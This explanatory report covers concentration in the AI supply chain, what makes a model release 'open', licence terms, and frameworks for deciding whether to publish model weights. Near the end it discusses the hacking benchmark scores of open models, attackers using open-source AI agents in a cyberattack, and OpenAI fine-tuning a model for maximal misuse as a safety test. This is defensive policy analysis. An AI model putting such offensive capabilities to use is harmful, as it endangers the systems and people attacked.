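# Open model releases, public-good law and public funding as alternatives to concentrated control of AI

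## Who controls advanced AI now, and what would it mean to spread that control?

A handful of companies, most of them American, develop and run the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They decide who may use those systems, for what purposes and at what price, though governments with authority over the companies can overrule these decisions. People worried by this arrangement have proposed three main ways to spread control. Developers could publish their models so that anyone can run a copy. Lawmakers could treat some AI capabilities as shared goods, for instance by requiring companies to serve all customers on similar terms. Governments or charities could pay for computers, models and research outside the companies.

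A model, the core of an AI system, is a mathematical program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes weights as values, such as the strengths of connections in a neural network, that training adjusts until the model performs its tasks. In training, the developer feeds the program text, images or other examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and it usually needs far less data and hardware than the original training. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Training and inference both use compute, or computing power, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips.

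The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so everyone else uses the model through a service run by the developer or a partner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are mostly closed.

### The layers of production

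Several companies help produce each ChatGPT answer. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, traces the chain as it stood a few years ago. The ChatGPT application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's data centres on chips that Nvidia designed and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made. The industry calls this arrangement a stack, and at every layer somebody can refuse access to those above.

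Chips are the bottom layer. AI models are usually trained on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. The article put Nvidia's share of the GPU business for AI at 80 to 95 percent, but that range is now dated and excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Even fewer firms can manufacture such chips. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its nearest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9 and 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, so TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher. Makers of the smallest chips depend on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the lithography machines that print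 the circuits, which cost up to $200 million each.

Any of these firms can refuse an order, and a government can forbid a sale. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Nvidia's official exports to China paused after the United States tightened controls on one of the company's chips.

The chips go into data centres, and many developers rent space there instead of building their own. The largest owners, known in the industry as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI, using Nvidia's H100 chip as a common unit, estimates that these five owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of some 5 million H100s, most of it in chips of its own design. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent,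 excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

The wider cloud market looks a little less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with 26 percent going to Amazon, 19 percent to Microsoft and 16 percent to Google. That total includes ordinary computing as well as AI.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute leading developers were using, rather than how much they owned, at the end of 2025. Its median estimates, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide enough that DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI. Together, these five leading American developers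 were using about 6.1 million, which is a little under a third of the world's stock if Google's 5 million is a quarter of it. As Epoch AI points out, a good deal of AI compute lies outside the frontier laboratories, although their share may rise sharply within a few years.

AI developers that rent compute are vulnerable to the companies that own it. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Google, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, is also a direct competitor. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a background note for competition officials, treats chips and cloud as parts of one supply chain. It observes that a single firm has a leading share at many levels of that chain, and that exclusive agreements can cut rivals off from compute or customers.

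Concentration is harder to measure for data, because there is no single market in which to compare companies' shares. Developers draw on the public web, licensed archives, commissioned examples and records of how customers use their products. Websites can block the programs that collect pages, publishers can withhold licences, and a company with a popular product can keep its usage records to itself. The OECD counts data, along with compute and skills, among the strongly concentrated inputs to AI. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe a feedback loop that would keep data concentrated: more users bring more data, which improves the model and attracts more users.

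The next layer is the model weights. The developer of a closed model can refuse anyone a copy, but it can also lose the ability to offer the model at all, as happened when a government order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. The compute estimates above roughly indicate how few companies can compete at this layer, and Sieker and colleagues describe an "emerging AI oligopoly" that builds on older monopolies in cloud computing and digital platforms. People usually download open-weight models from a model hub, a website that hosts models. The hub can take the file down, but neither the hub nor the developer can recall the copies that people already have.

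Customers reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The provider can cut off a customer, as Anthropic did with the coding-tool maker Windsurf. It can also exclude a country, forbid a use or raise the price. Cloud companies also sell this kind of access by reselling other firms' models. In 2025 such sales of Anthropic's Claude models brought in roughly $1 billion, which Epoch AI estimates was 20 to 25 percent of the revenue from running those models.

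Applications, the products that people use directly, are the top layer. This layer is crowded and fairly easy to enter, but most newcomers depend on somebody else's model, and some of the largest products belong to the model developers. OpenAI's products have around a billion users. Google operates at nearly every level. It designs chips, owns data centres, trains models, sells access to them and runs consumer applications, so its market share in any single layer understates its overall position.

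### What kind of good is a model?

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep people from using it. A sandwich is both, while the beam of a lighthouse is neither, which makes the beam a public good in the technical sense that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1954. The term does not imply that the good benefits the public. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, is excludable but not rival. A fishery on the open sea is rival but hard to keep people out of.

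Zhang and Zhang call large language models "quasi-public goods" because many people can use one at once, but its owner can still restrict access. The label is reasonable for a model as a whole, but it covers several things that differ in whether many people can use them at once and whether an owner can restrict access to them.

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep people out? | Type of good |
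|---|---|---|---|
| Published algorithm | No | No | Public good |
| Downloadable weights | No | Hardly, once copies circulate | Close to a public good |
| Closed API | When the servers are busy | Yes | Club good, up to capacity |
| Hour of chip time | Yes | Yes | Private good |

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a clear example of a public good. Researchers introduced it in 2017, and any number of engineers can build on the idea without using it up. Downloadable model weights are nearly a public good too. A million downloads leave the file unchanged, and although a licence can forbid certain uses or users, the developer cannot remotely disable a copy on someone else's machine. Running the model requires chips, however, so users still have to pay for hardware even when the model is free.

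The tests need some care when applied to a closed API. Zhang and Zhang say that a language model can serve millions of people at once with almost no extra cost for each additional user. This is true of the weights but doubtful for the service. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of the company's compute went to inference, which suggests it spent something like $8 billion on answering requests. Zhang and Zhang's own measure of non-rivalry allows for crowding. It is *q*\*/(*q*\* + *Q*), where *Q* is the number of users and *q*\* is the number at which congestion begins. The measure is close to 1 when there is plenty of spare capacity and falls to one half when users reach the threshold. Congestion occurs because two customers cannot both have the same chip-hour, which rented for roughly $2 on an H100 in 2024.

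The distinction between these goods matters for policy. Suppliers cannot charge for a pure public good, so they tend to make too little of it unless someone else pays or they profit in some other way. The supplier of a club good can charge for it, but shuts out people whom it could serve cheaply. In Zhang and Zhang's theoretical model, a company makes its product more exclusive until the extra profit from doing so equals what it loses in users, technical progress and reputation. They conclude that companies will choose to be more closed than a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would want. But social harms in their model depend on how much people use an AI system and on the developer's market share, not directly on openness. The model therefore largely leaves out the possibility that publishing weights might itself help people do damage, and anyone worried about that has no reason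 to accept the conclusion as it stands.

### Four meanings of "decentralised"

People who want AI to be decentralised may want any of four things: many developers, many holders of model weights, many owners of compute, or shared decision-making. An industry can have any one of these without the others.

Control is spread among many developers when several independent organisations can train capable models, so a customer refused by one company can try another. This is already partly true at the frontier, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete. But OpenAI and Anthropic are less independent than they seem, because they rely on hardware that other companies own.

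Many people can hold model weights even if only one company develops the models. If a single company trained every good model and published the weights, millions of people could run and modify their own copies, but they would all depend on that company for new models.

Ownership of compute could spread among firms, among countries, or both. Dividing the five hyperscalers' chips equally among them would make the market more competitive, but all five are American, so one government would still have authority over all of them. Sieker and colleagues rank AI projects on six levels of "publicness", and the top two levels differ in who owns the machines. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo model is fully open, meaning that its weights, training code and data are public, but it relies on commercial computing. Spain's Alia ranks one level higher because its computing infrastructure is also public.

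Shared decision-making concerns who has a say in what a model is for, which safeguards it has and when to release it, and has little to do with how many copies or data centres exist. A cooperative owned by its users could run one model in one building and still put these questions to its members. If ten thousand people instead have private copies of the same weights, each person decides only how to use their own copy.

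Openly releasing a model's weights increases the number of people who hold them. It can also increase the number of developers, because fine-tuning an existing model costs much less than training a new one. But it does not redistribute chips or give outsiders any say over what the original developer does next. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that open models leave the oligopolies in hardware and cloud computing intact, and that firms in those industries can use their position against the businesses that depend on them.

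A neutrality duty would legally require a provider to serve similar customers on similar terms, even when they compete with it. This would limit the provider's power to refuse customers without changing who holds the weights or chips. It would protect application makers and the developers that rent their compute. It would also share decision-making in a limited sense, since legislators and courts would decide which refusals are acceptable. Structural separation, one stronger option, would bar a company from owning businesses at two layers at once, so it could put a cloud provider and a model developer under different owners.

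Public funding is the most direct way to add owners of compute, because a state or a group of universities can buy chips. It can also support new developers, and it adds holders of weights if those developers publish their models. But chip time is a private good even when the public pays for it, so somebody has to choose among the applicants. If a ministry alone chooses, control moves from a company to a government without becoming more widely shared.

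## What must be published for a model to count as open?

Developers use the word "open" for releases that range from a single file of weights to a full record of how they made a model. What outsiders need depends on what they want to do with the model. Weights and a way to run them are enough for basic use and adaptation, but a thorough audit for faults requires more, and reproducing the model from scratch requires nearly everything.

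### The parts of a release

The weights matter most because only the developer can supply them. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, and can also study its internal calculations, which customers of a closed model cannot do. But the hardware needed to run a large model is a serious obstacle. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Enthusiasts sometimes manage with much less hardware. Willison also mentions someone who ran the smaller Kimi K2.5 on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, at about 1.7 tokens (word fragments) a second.

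Inference code loads the weights and uses them to produce answers. It depends on the model's architecture, which defines how the weights fit together. An outsider who knows the architecture can usually write new inference code, so leaving it out of a release is more of an inconvenience than a barrier. Huawei, for example, announced support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips.

Training code contains the procedure and settings that produced the weights. Outsiders can use it to check a developer's account of the training and to repeat the method on other data or on a model of another size. Even a partial release can be useful. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, describes a member who shared a fine-tuned model and its training method but lacked the resources to train larger versions. Other members donated computing power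 and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

The training data lets an auditor check whether a model learned from private records, whether it trained on the questions in a published test, and how well the data covers a particular language or group. Fine-tuning data deserves separate attention because it shapes how a chatbot treats its users and what it refuses to do. With the data and the training code, an outsider can in principle reproduce the model. Few can afford to, and even a system's creators struggle to repeat its training reliably, according to *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Reproduction therefore usually means building a roughly equivalent model.

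Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. Researchers can use them to find out when a model acquired an ability or a bias, and other developers can resume training from them. Developers differ on whether they also publish the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. People who want to adapt a model to a very different purpose often prefer to start from the base model.

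Evaluation results are the model's scores on tests. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders often cannot reproduce these scores because developers disclose too little about their methods. Publishing the test code and questions helps outsiders reproduce the scores. Lastly, the licence determines what people may lawfully do with all these materials, so a developer can publish every file and still forbid commercial use.

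### Three standards

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition is a pass-or-fail test. To pass, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list all data that others can find publicly or buy.

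Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. The fully open OLMo passed, and so did Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The OSI does not certify individual models, so these results have no official standing.

The Model Openness Framework, a project of the Linux Foundation, instead sorts releases into three classes by completeness. For Class III, "Open Model", a developer must publish the architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short descriptions of the model and its data. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, along with the test data. Class I, "Open Science", adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code used to prepare them and intermediate checkpoints. Everything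 needs an open licence except the training datasets, which may have any licence or none. A model whose weights carry a usage restriction therefore doesn't qualify for any class, even if everything else is public.

The European Open Source AI Index, which researchers in the Netherlands maintain, treats openness as a matter of degree, or "a gradient and composite notion". Its current entries cover twelve features, including separate ones for the data and weights of both the base model and the finished model. The licence is one of the twelve and cannot disqualify a release by itself.

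BLOOM, a model built by an international group of researchers, shows how much this choice matters. Its licence forbids certain uses, so White and colleagues call it only "source-available", and the OSI's volunteers thought it would probably pass only if its legal terms changed. Yet BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version, is third among about 120 entries on the August 2026 list of the European Open Source AI Index. A company deciding whether it can safely build a product on BLOOM should care about the licence, while a researcher studying how BLOOM learned may reasonably care more about the data.

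EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026) reports that G7 digital ministers approved a "shared language" on AI openness in May 2026, with contributions from the OSI.

### Must developers publish the training data?

The OSI's "data information" rule, the most disputed part of its definition, sorts data into four kinds. Developers must share data they can legally pass on. For data that is merely public, or that others can obtain, possibly for a fee, they must explain where to get it. For data they cannot share, such as medical records, they need only provide a detailed description.

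The OSI's main reason is that laws that permit training on data often do not permit republishing it, and privacy law gives people rights over their health records. If open-source developers had to publish all their training data, they could train only on fully open data, while their closed competitors could use far more. In a discussion that followed the OSI's *Explaining the concept of data information*, one commenter pointed out that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining let developers copy protected works for training, but not put those works online. Restricting training to public-domain works would not fully solve the problem, because copyright expires at different times in different countries. For example, the earliest version of Mickey Mouse is free to use in the United States but still protected in Germany.

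The OSI also argues that training data is not the equivalent of source code. Programmers change ordinary software by editing its source code, whereas people who want to change a model usually start from the weights and fine-tune them. The volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a system than the data itself.

Critics reply that people cannot properly study a system without seeing what went into it. The researchers behind the European Open Source AI Index hold that open-source generative AI must include full access to the sources of its training data. When the French company Mistral released weights without data, Liesenfeld (2025) argued for the index that outsiders cannot truly evaluate a model or test its legal compliance unless its developer documents the data. This argument is strong against releasing weights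 alone but weaker against the OSI, which requires documentation. It is harder to say whether a description is enough when nobody can check it against the data.

Another commenter in the OSI discussion, a longtime contributor to the Debian operating system, suggested asking whether the original author has an advantage over everyone else who wants to modify the work. A developer with a large private dataset does, even after describing the data perfectly, because only that developer can retrain on it. The OSI's approach accepts this advantage so that open-source AI can exist in fields such as medicine. That compromise seems reasonable for hospital records but is harder to justify for a web company's usage logs. The company may be unable to share the logs for privacy reasons, but they also help it stay ahead of competitors.

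In practice the dispute affects few of the best-known models, because many of their developers do not publish even information about the training data. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) called the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek "at best" open weights, because the company kept its training data and crucial parts of the training process private.

### What licences forbid, and how far developers enforce them

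Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let users run, change, sell and redistribute the material as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence terms. But these licences were written for software, and White and colleagues argue that weights are data and need a data licence. They warn that a developer who releases weights under a software licence might be able to demand royalties after many people have adopted the model. Nobody has tested this in court, and it is also unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all.

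Custom licences add conditions, usually to protect the developer's business. Meta's Llama licences let most companies use the models commercially, but a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Users must also credit Llama and follow Meta's list of prohibited uses. Llama 2's licence barred users from using the model's outputs to improve competing language models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) objects that the Llama licence is revocable and that Meta can attach stricter terms to later models.

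Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The K2 licence, from July 2025, was the MIT licence plus a requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the model's name. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked the OSI's licensing list whether this was a new form of "badgeware", software whose licence makes users display the maker's brand. A year later, the licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page kept that condition and added another. Businesses that sell access to language models now need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million in a year. Purely internal use is exempt.

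Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but Moonshot has a say over which large companies may sell it as a service. Willison found seven providers offering the model at release, most at Moonshot's own price, which may mean they had already reached agreements with the company. Willison also credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

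Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) restrict what people do with a model, whatever the size of their business. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) describes the open versions, known as OpenRAIL, as an attempt to prevent misuse while keeping many benefits of openness. BLOOM's licence, for example, forbids using the model to give medical advice or to generate falsehoods intended to harm, and requires anyone who shares the model to pass on these restrictions. These licences fail the OSI's test because they limit what people may use a model for.

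Enforcement appears weak. White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65 percent of models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, had no licence. They also describe people who fine-tune a restrictively licensed model and republish it under Apache 2.0, which the original terms do not allow. A developer is unlikely to notice a forbidden use on a private machine, which is a particular problem for RAIL licences. Limits on large businesses are easier to enforce because a popular product is visible.

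One such case arose in March 2026, when reports emerged that the coding-tool company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with a hosting company. This suggests that these licences mainly give large users a reason to make a deal. No court seems to have ruled yet on what happens if a large user refuses.

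### Three releases compared

The table below compares OLMo 3.1, a fully open model, with Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, and Llama 4. The OLMo column draws on the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry and on Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, which describes the checkpoints and training logs. The Kimi column draws on the index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) entry. Meta publishes Llama 4's weights, code to run them and its own test scores, but the index's researchers find very little else open about the Llama models.

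| Part | OLMo 3.1 32B Think | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base model's weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference code | Yes | Not in its code repository, but other software can run it | Yes |
| Training code | Yes | No | No |
| Base training data | Yes | No | No |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes | No | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes | No | No |
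| Evaluation results | Yes, with tools to repeat tests | Results only | Results only |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Modified MIT | Custom, with conditions |

Outsiders with enough hardware can run and adapt all three models, but only OLMo's developer has published enough for them to fully audit the model or try to reproduce it. Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 would not qualify even for the framework's Class III, because neither has an unmodified open licence. Moonshot has since published somewhat more with Kimi K3, which came with a technical report and some of the company's software for running models efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). That software makes the model cheaper to use but does not reveal what data it was trained on.

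### Are weights enough?

James Landay, a director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that releases of this kind should not be called "open". Landay grants that people can download the weights and run them without sharing their data with the developer, but they cannot see how the developer built the model, what it learned from or why it behaves as it does. Landay calls such releases "open distribution". Researchers therefore cannot study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions or properly audit how fairly it represents different populations. If "open" comes to mean only "downloadable", Landay expects power to remain with a few laboratories, some of them now Chinese.

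Landay also points out that major advances such as the transformer came from published research that others could build on. This is good evidence for publishing methods but weaker evidence for publishing datasets, since engineers could use the transformer without seeing its inventors' training data. Stanford HAI says its own standard follows the framework's Class I, but the standard accepts a thoroughly documented, auditable account of the data in place of the data itself, which brings it closer to the OSI's position.

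One objection is that most users need only the weights. Lee and colleagues collected over 50,000 posts from r/LocalLLaMA, from March 2023 to January 2025, and closely analysed 134 of them along with 2,270 comments. Some members, whom the researchers call "purists", wanted the training code and data. Others, the "pragmatists", cared about what a release let them do, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless" because so few people could afford to retrain it. Members valued local models because a provider could not change them without warning and because private information stayed on their own machines. One member needed this privacy for work in therapy. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens locally cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API.

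Download figures also suggest that few people rejected Llama because Meta had not published its training data. In May 2025, Tan and colleagues counted 6 million monthly downloads of Llama 3.1-8B and 29,000 of OLMo 2-7B, which is similar in size but fully open. Meta's fame and the many tools built around Llama probably explain part of this roughly 200-fold gap. The Reddit study is weaker evidence about users in general, because it covers enthusiasts on one forum and does not measure how many of them held each view.

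A developer in the OSI discussion suggested that much of the disagreement is about which freedom people rank highest. Those who mainly want to use and modify a model need the weights, while those who want to understand it need to know about the data. This seems right, but it does not fully answer Landay, because people can benefit from an audit they would never do themselves. A clinic that runs a model privately may have no use for several trillion words of training text, but it has good reason to want an independent researcher to have searched them. Users who need only the current weights also depend on the developer for future ones, and the licence terms can change quickly, as Moonshot's did between K2 and K3.

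## What rules should decide whether a model's weights are released?

A developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, even if it tightens the licence on its next model. It therefore has to run any check that might stop a release before it publishes the weights. Developers have no common standard for what to test or which results should stop a release, so each company decides for itself.

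### Early releases

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first widely discussed attempt to release a model cautiously. It announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It did not release the weights of another large language model until 2025.

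Meta tried vetting users when it released its first LLaMA model in February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within weeks somebody had posted the files publicly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites this release as evidence that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce. In July 2023, Meta offered Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

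In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024, advising the government not to restrict the weights of the models then available, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The NTIA assessed much weaker models than those developers publish today, so its advice is now mainly of historical interest.

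### Comparing a release with what already exists

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. An open model that can describe a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same description is on the web. They applied their six-step framework to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

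1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies the misuse, the likely attackers and their resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program masses of unusual input until something breaks. They also need only one working flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
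3. **Assess the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first and repair what they find. They can also add layers of protection, so that one flaw does not expose a whole system, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had automated this work with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a provider cannot easily tell a criminal's search for flaws from a security engineer's.
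5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Language models can improve fuzzers and explain how malicious software works, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumed that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

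Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made it easy for non-experts to produce such images of a specific person and had already caused documented harm. A general verdict on whether open models are dangerous would hide this difference. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against their framework and found that six were incomplete.

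The 2024 conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it outscored the closed models Fable 5, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI. Shortly before, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. There is also more evidence of benefits to defenders. By Z.ai's own count, which Axios reports, the company's models have found over 2,400 flaws in other people's software, more than 1,000 of which it rates as critical or high in severity.

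A developer could complete all six steps of the framework and still not know whether publishing a model's weights would help defenders more than attackers, or whether to publish them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and that it does not cover threats nobody has thought of.

### When small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. If each release raises the existing risk by 10 percent, no single increase looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its original level.

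Whether a step looks small also depends on the test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, modestly higher than the 77.2 percent of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June 2026. But Z.ai's figures, compared in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), show a much larger rise on ExploitBench, from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. The models attackers can already use are a better baseline than the best closed model, and GLM-5.3 was a considerable step beyond them. It looks unremarkable next to the best closed model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which scored 78 percent on ExploitBench, as the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, and most attackers cannot get it.

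The usual remedy is a fixed limit on total risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, then ask whether a release would exceed it. But a limit adopted by one company achieves little once a competitor has published an equally dangerous model. A marginal comparison describes fairly well what a single developer can change by holding back, but if every developer relies on it, the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest. A fixed limit prevents this only if it applies to all developers.

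### Tiers, stages and delays

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system in which access to a model depends on how safe it has proved to be. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on risk thresholds and test methods. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help them describe realistic threats, and security agencies could contribute classified information. Developers would have to meet these standards before publishing a model.

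The evidence could be presented as a safety case, which consists of precise claims about a model, evidence for each claim, and an argument connecting the two. One claim might be that the model gives a trained biologist no significant help in making a pathogen, even with its safeguards removed. The developer would have to support this by testing a version without them, because refusals by the original model would prove little.

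Özcan and colleagues describe several levels of access but do not number them or set the capability at which each would apply.

| Access | Who gets it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Download, run and alter the weights |
| Verified download | Credentialed researchers | Work with the weights under security rules |
| Sandbox | Researchers and developers | Experiment in a controlled environment without holding the weights |
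| No release | Nobody outside the developer | Nothing, unless better safeguards or new evidence change the decision |

Under the proposal, open release would remain suitable for most models, and verified downloads would be for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. The proposal cites medical databases such as UK Biobank, which gives researchers access to sensitive data after checking their applications. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights is a reason for caution, since one careless or dishonest recipient can make a model public. A sandbox is safer because the weights never leave the provider. A larger problem is that the proposal doesn't set the thresholds, so two safety institutes could both adopt it and make opposite decisions about the same model.

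Release rules can also require staged access, in which a model is opened to more people over time. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from the American developer Thinking Machines, suggests giving security teams early access through an API so that they can find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before the weights were published. Until then, the provider can watch for misuse and cut people off. Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so this arrangement also suits its business.

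Tiers and stages can work together. A tier sets how much access to allow given the model's current risk, while stages let the developer gather evidence and move the model to a more open tier. Thinking Machines stresses that the process does not have to end with publication.

A stricter rule would delay publication until defences are ready. Such a rule makes most sense for software flaws, which people can often repair once they know about them. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on its narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use such a gap to find flaws before attackers have similar tools. A few months would help much less against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take years. Thinking Machines concedes that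 it does not yet know how to measure whether defences are ready. Without such a measure, a developer could justify almost any delay.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, combine several of these ideas. The framework is a joint project of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk remains broadly acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards.
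- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

When deciding whether to release a model's weights, developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a modified version could do and how well society could absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones, because developers can no longer monitor or block users once a model is open.

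Tse and colleagues also scale testing to a model's position relative to the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below it needs only a simplified evaluation. This saves smaller developers a lot of work, but it brings back the problem of the moving baseline. As closed models improve, a model that would need an audit today could qualify for light testing in two years, even though it is just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the growth in total risk calls for a new threshold.

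### What developers do before release

Many companies have safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. These frameworks do not necessarily work for open weights, because developers cannot monitor use or ban accounts once people run their own copies. A framework for open releases has to account for what a determined person could do with the model after altering it.

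Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it promised to test them under its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons. It also postponed the release for more safety work. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber misuse, then compared the results with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and OpenAI judged that the fine-tuned model did not substantially advance what open models could already do.

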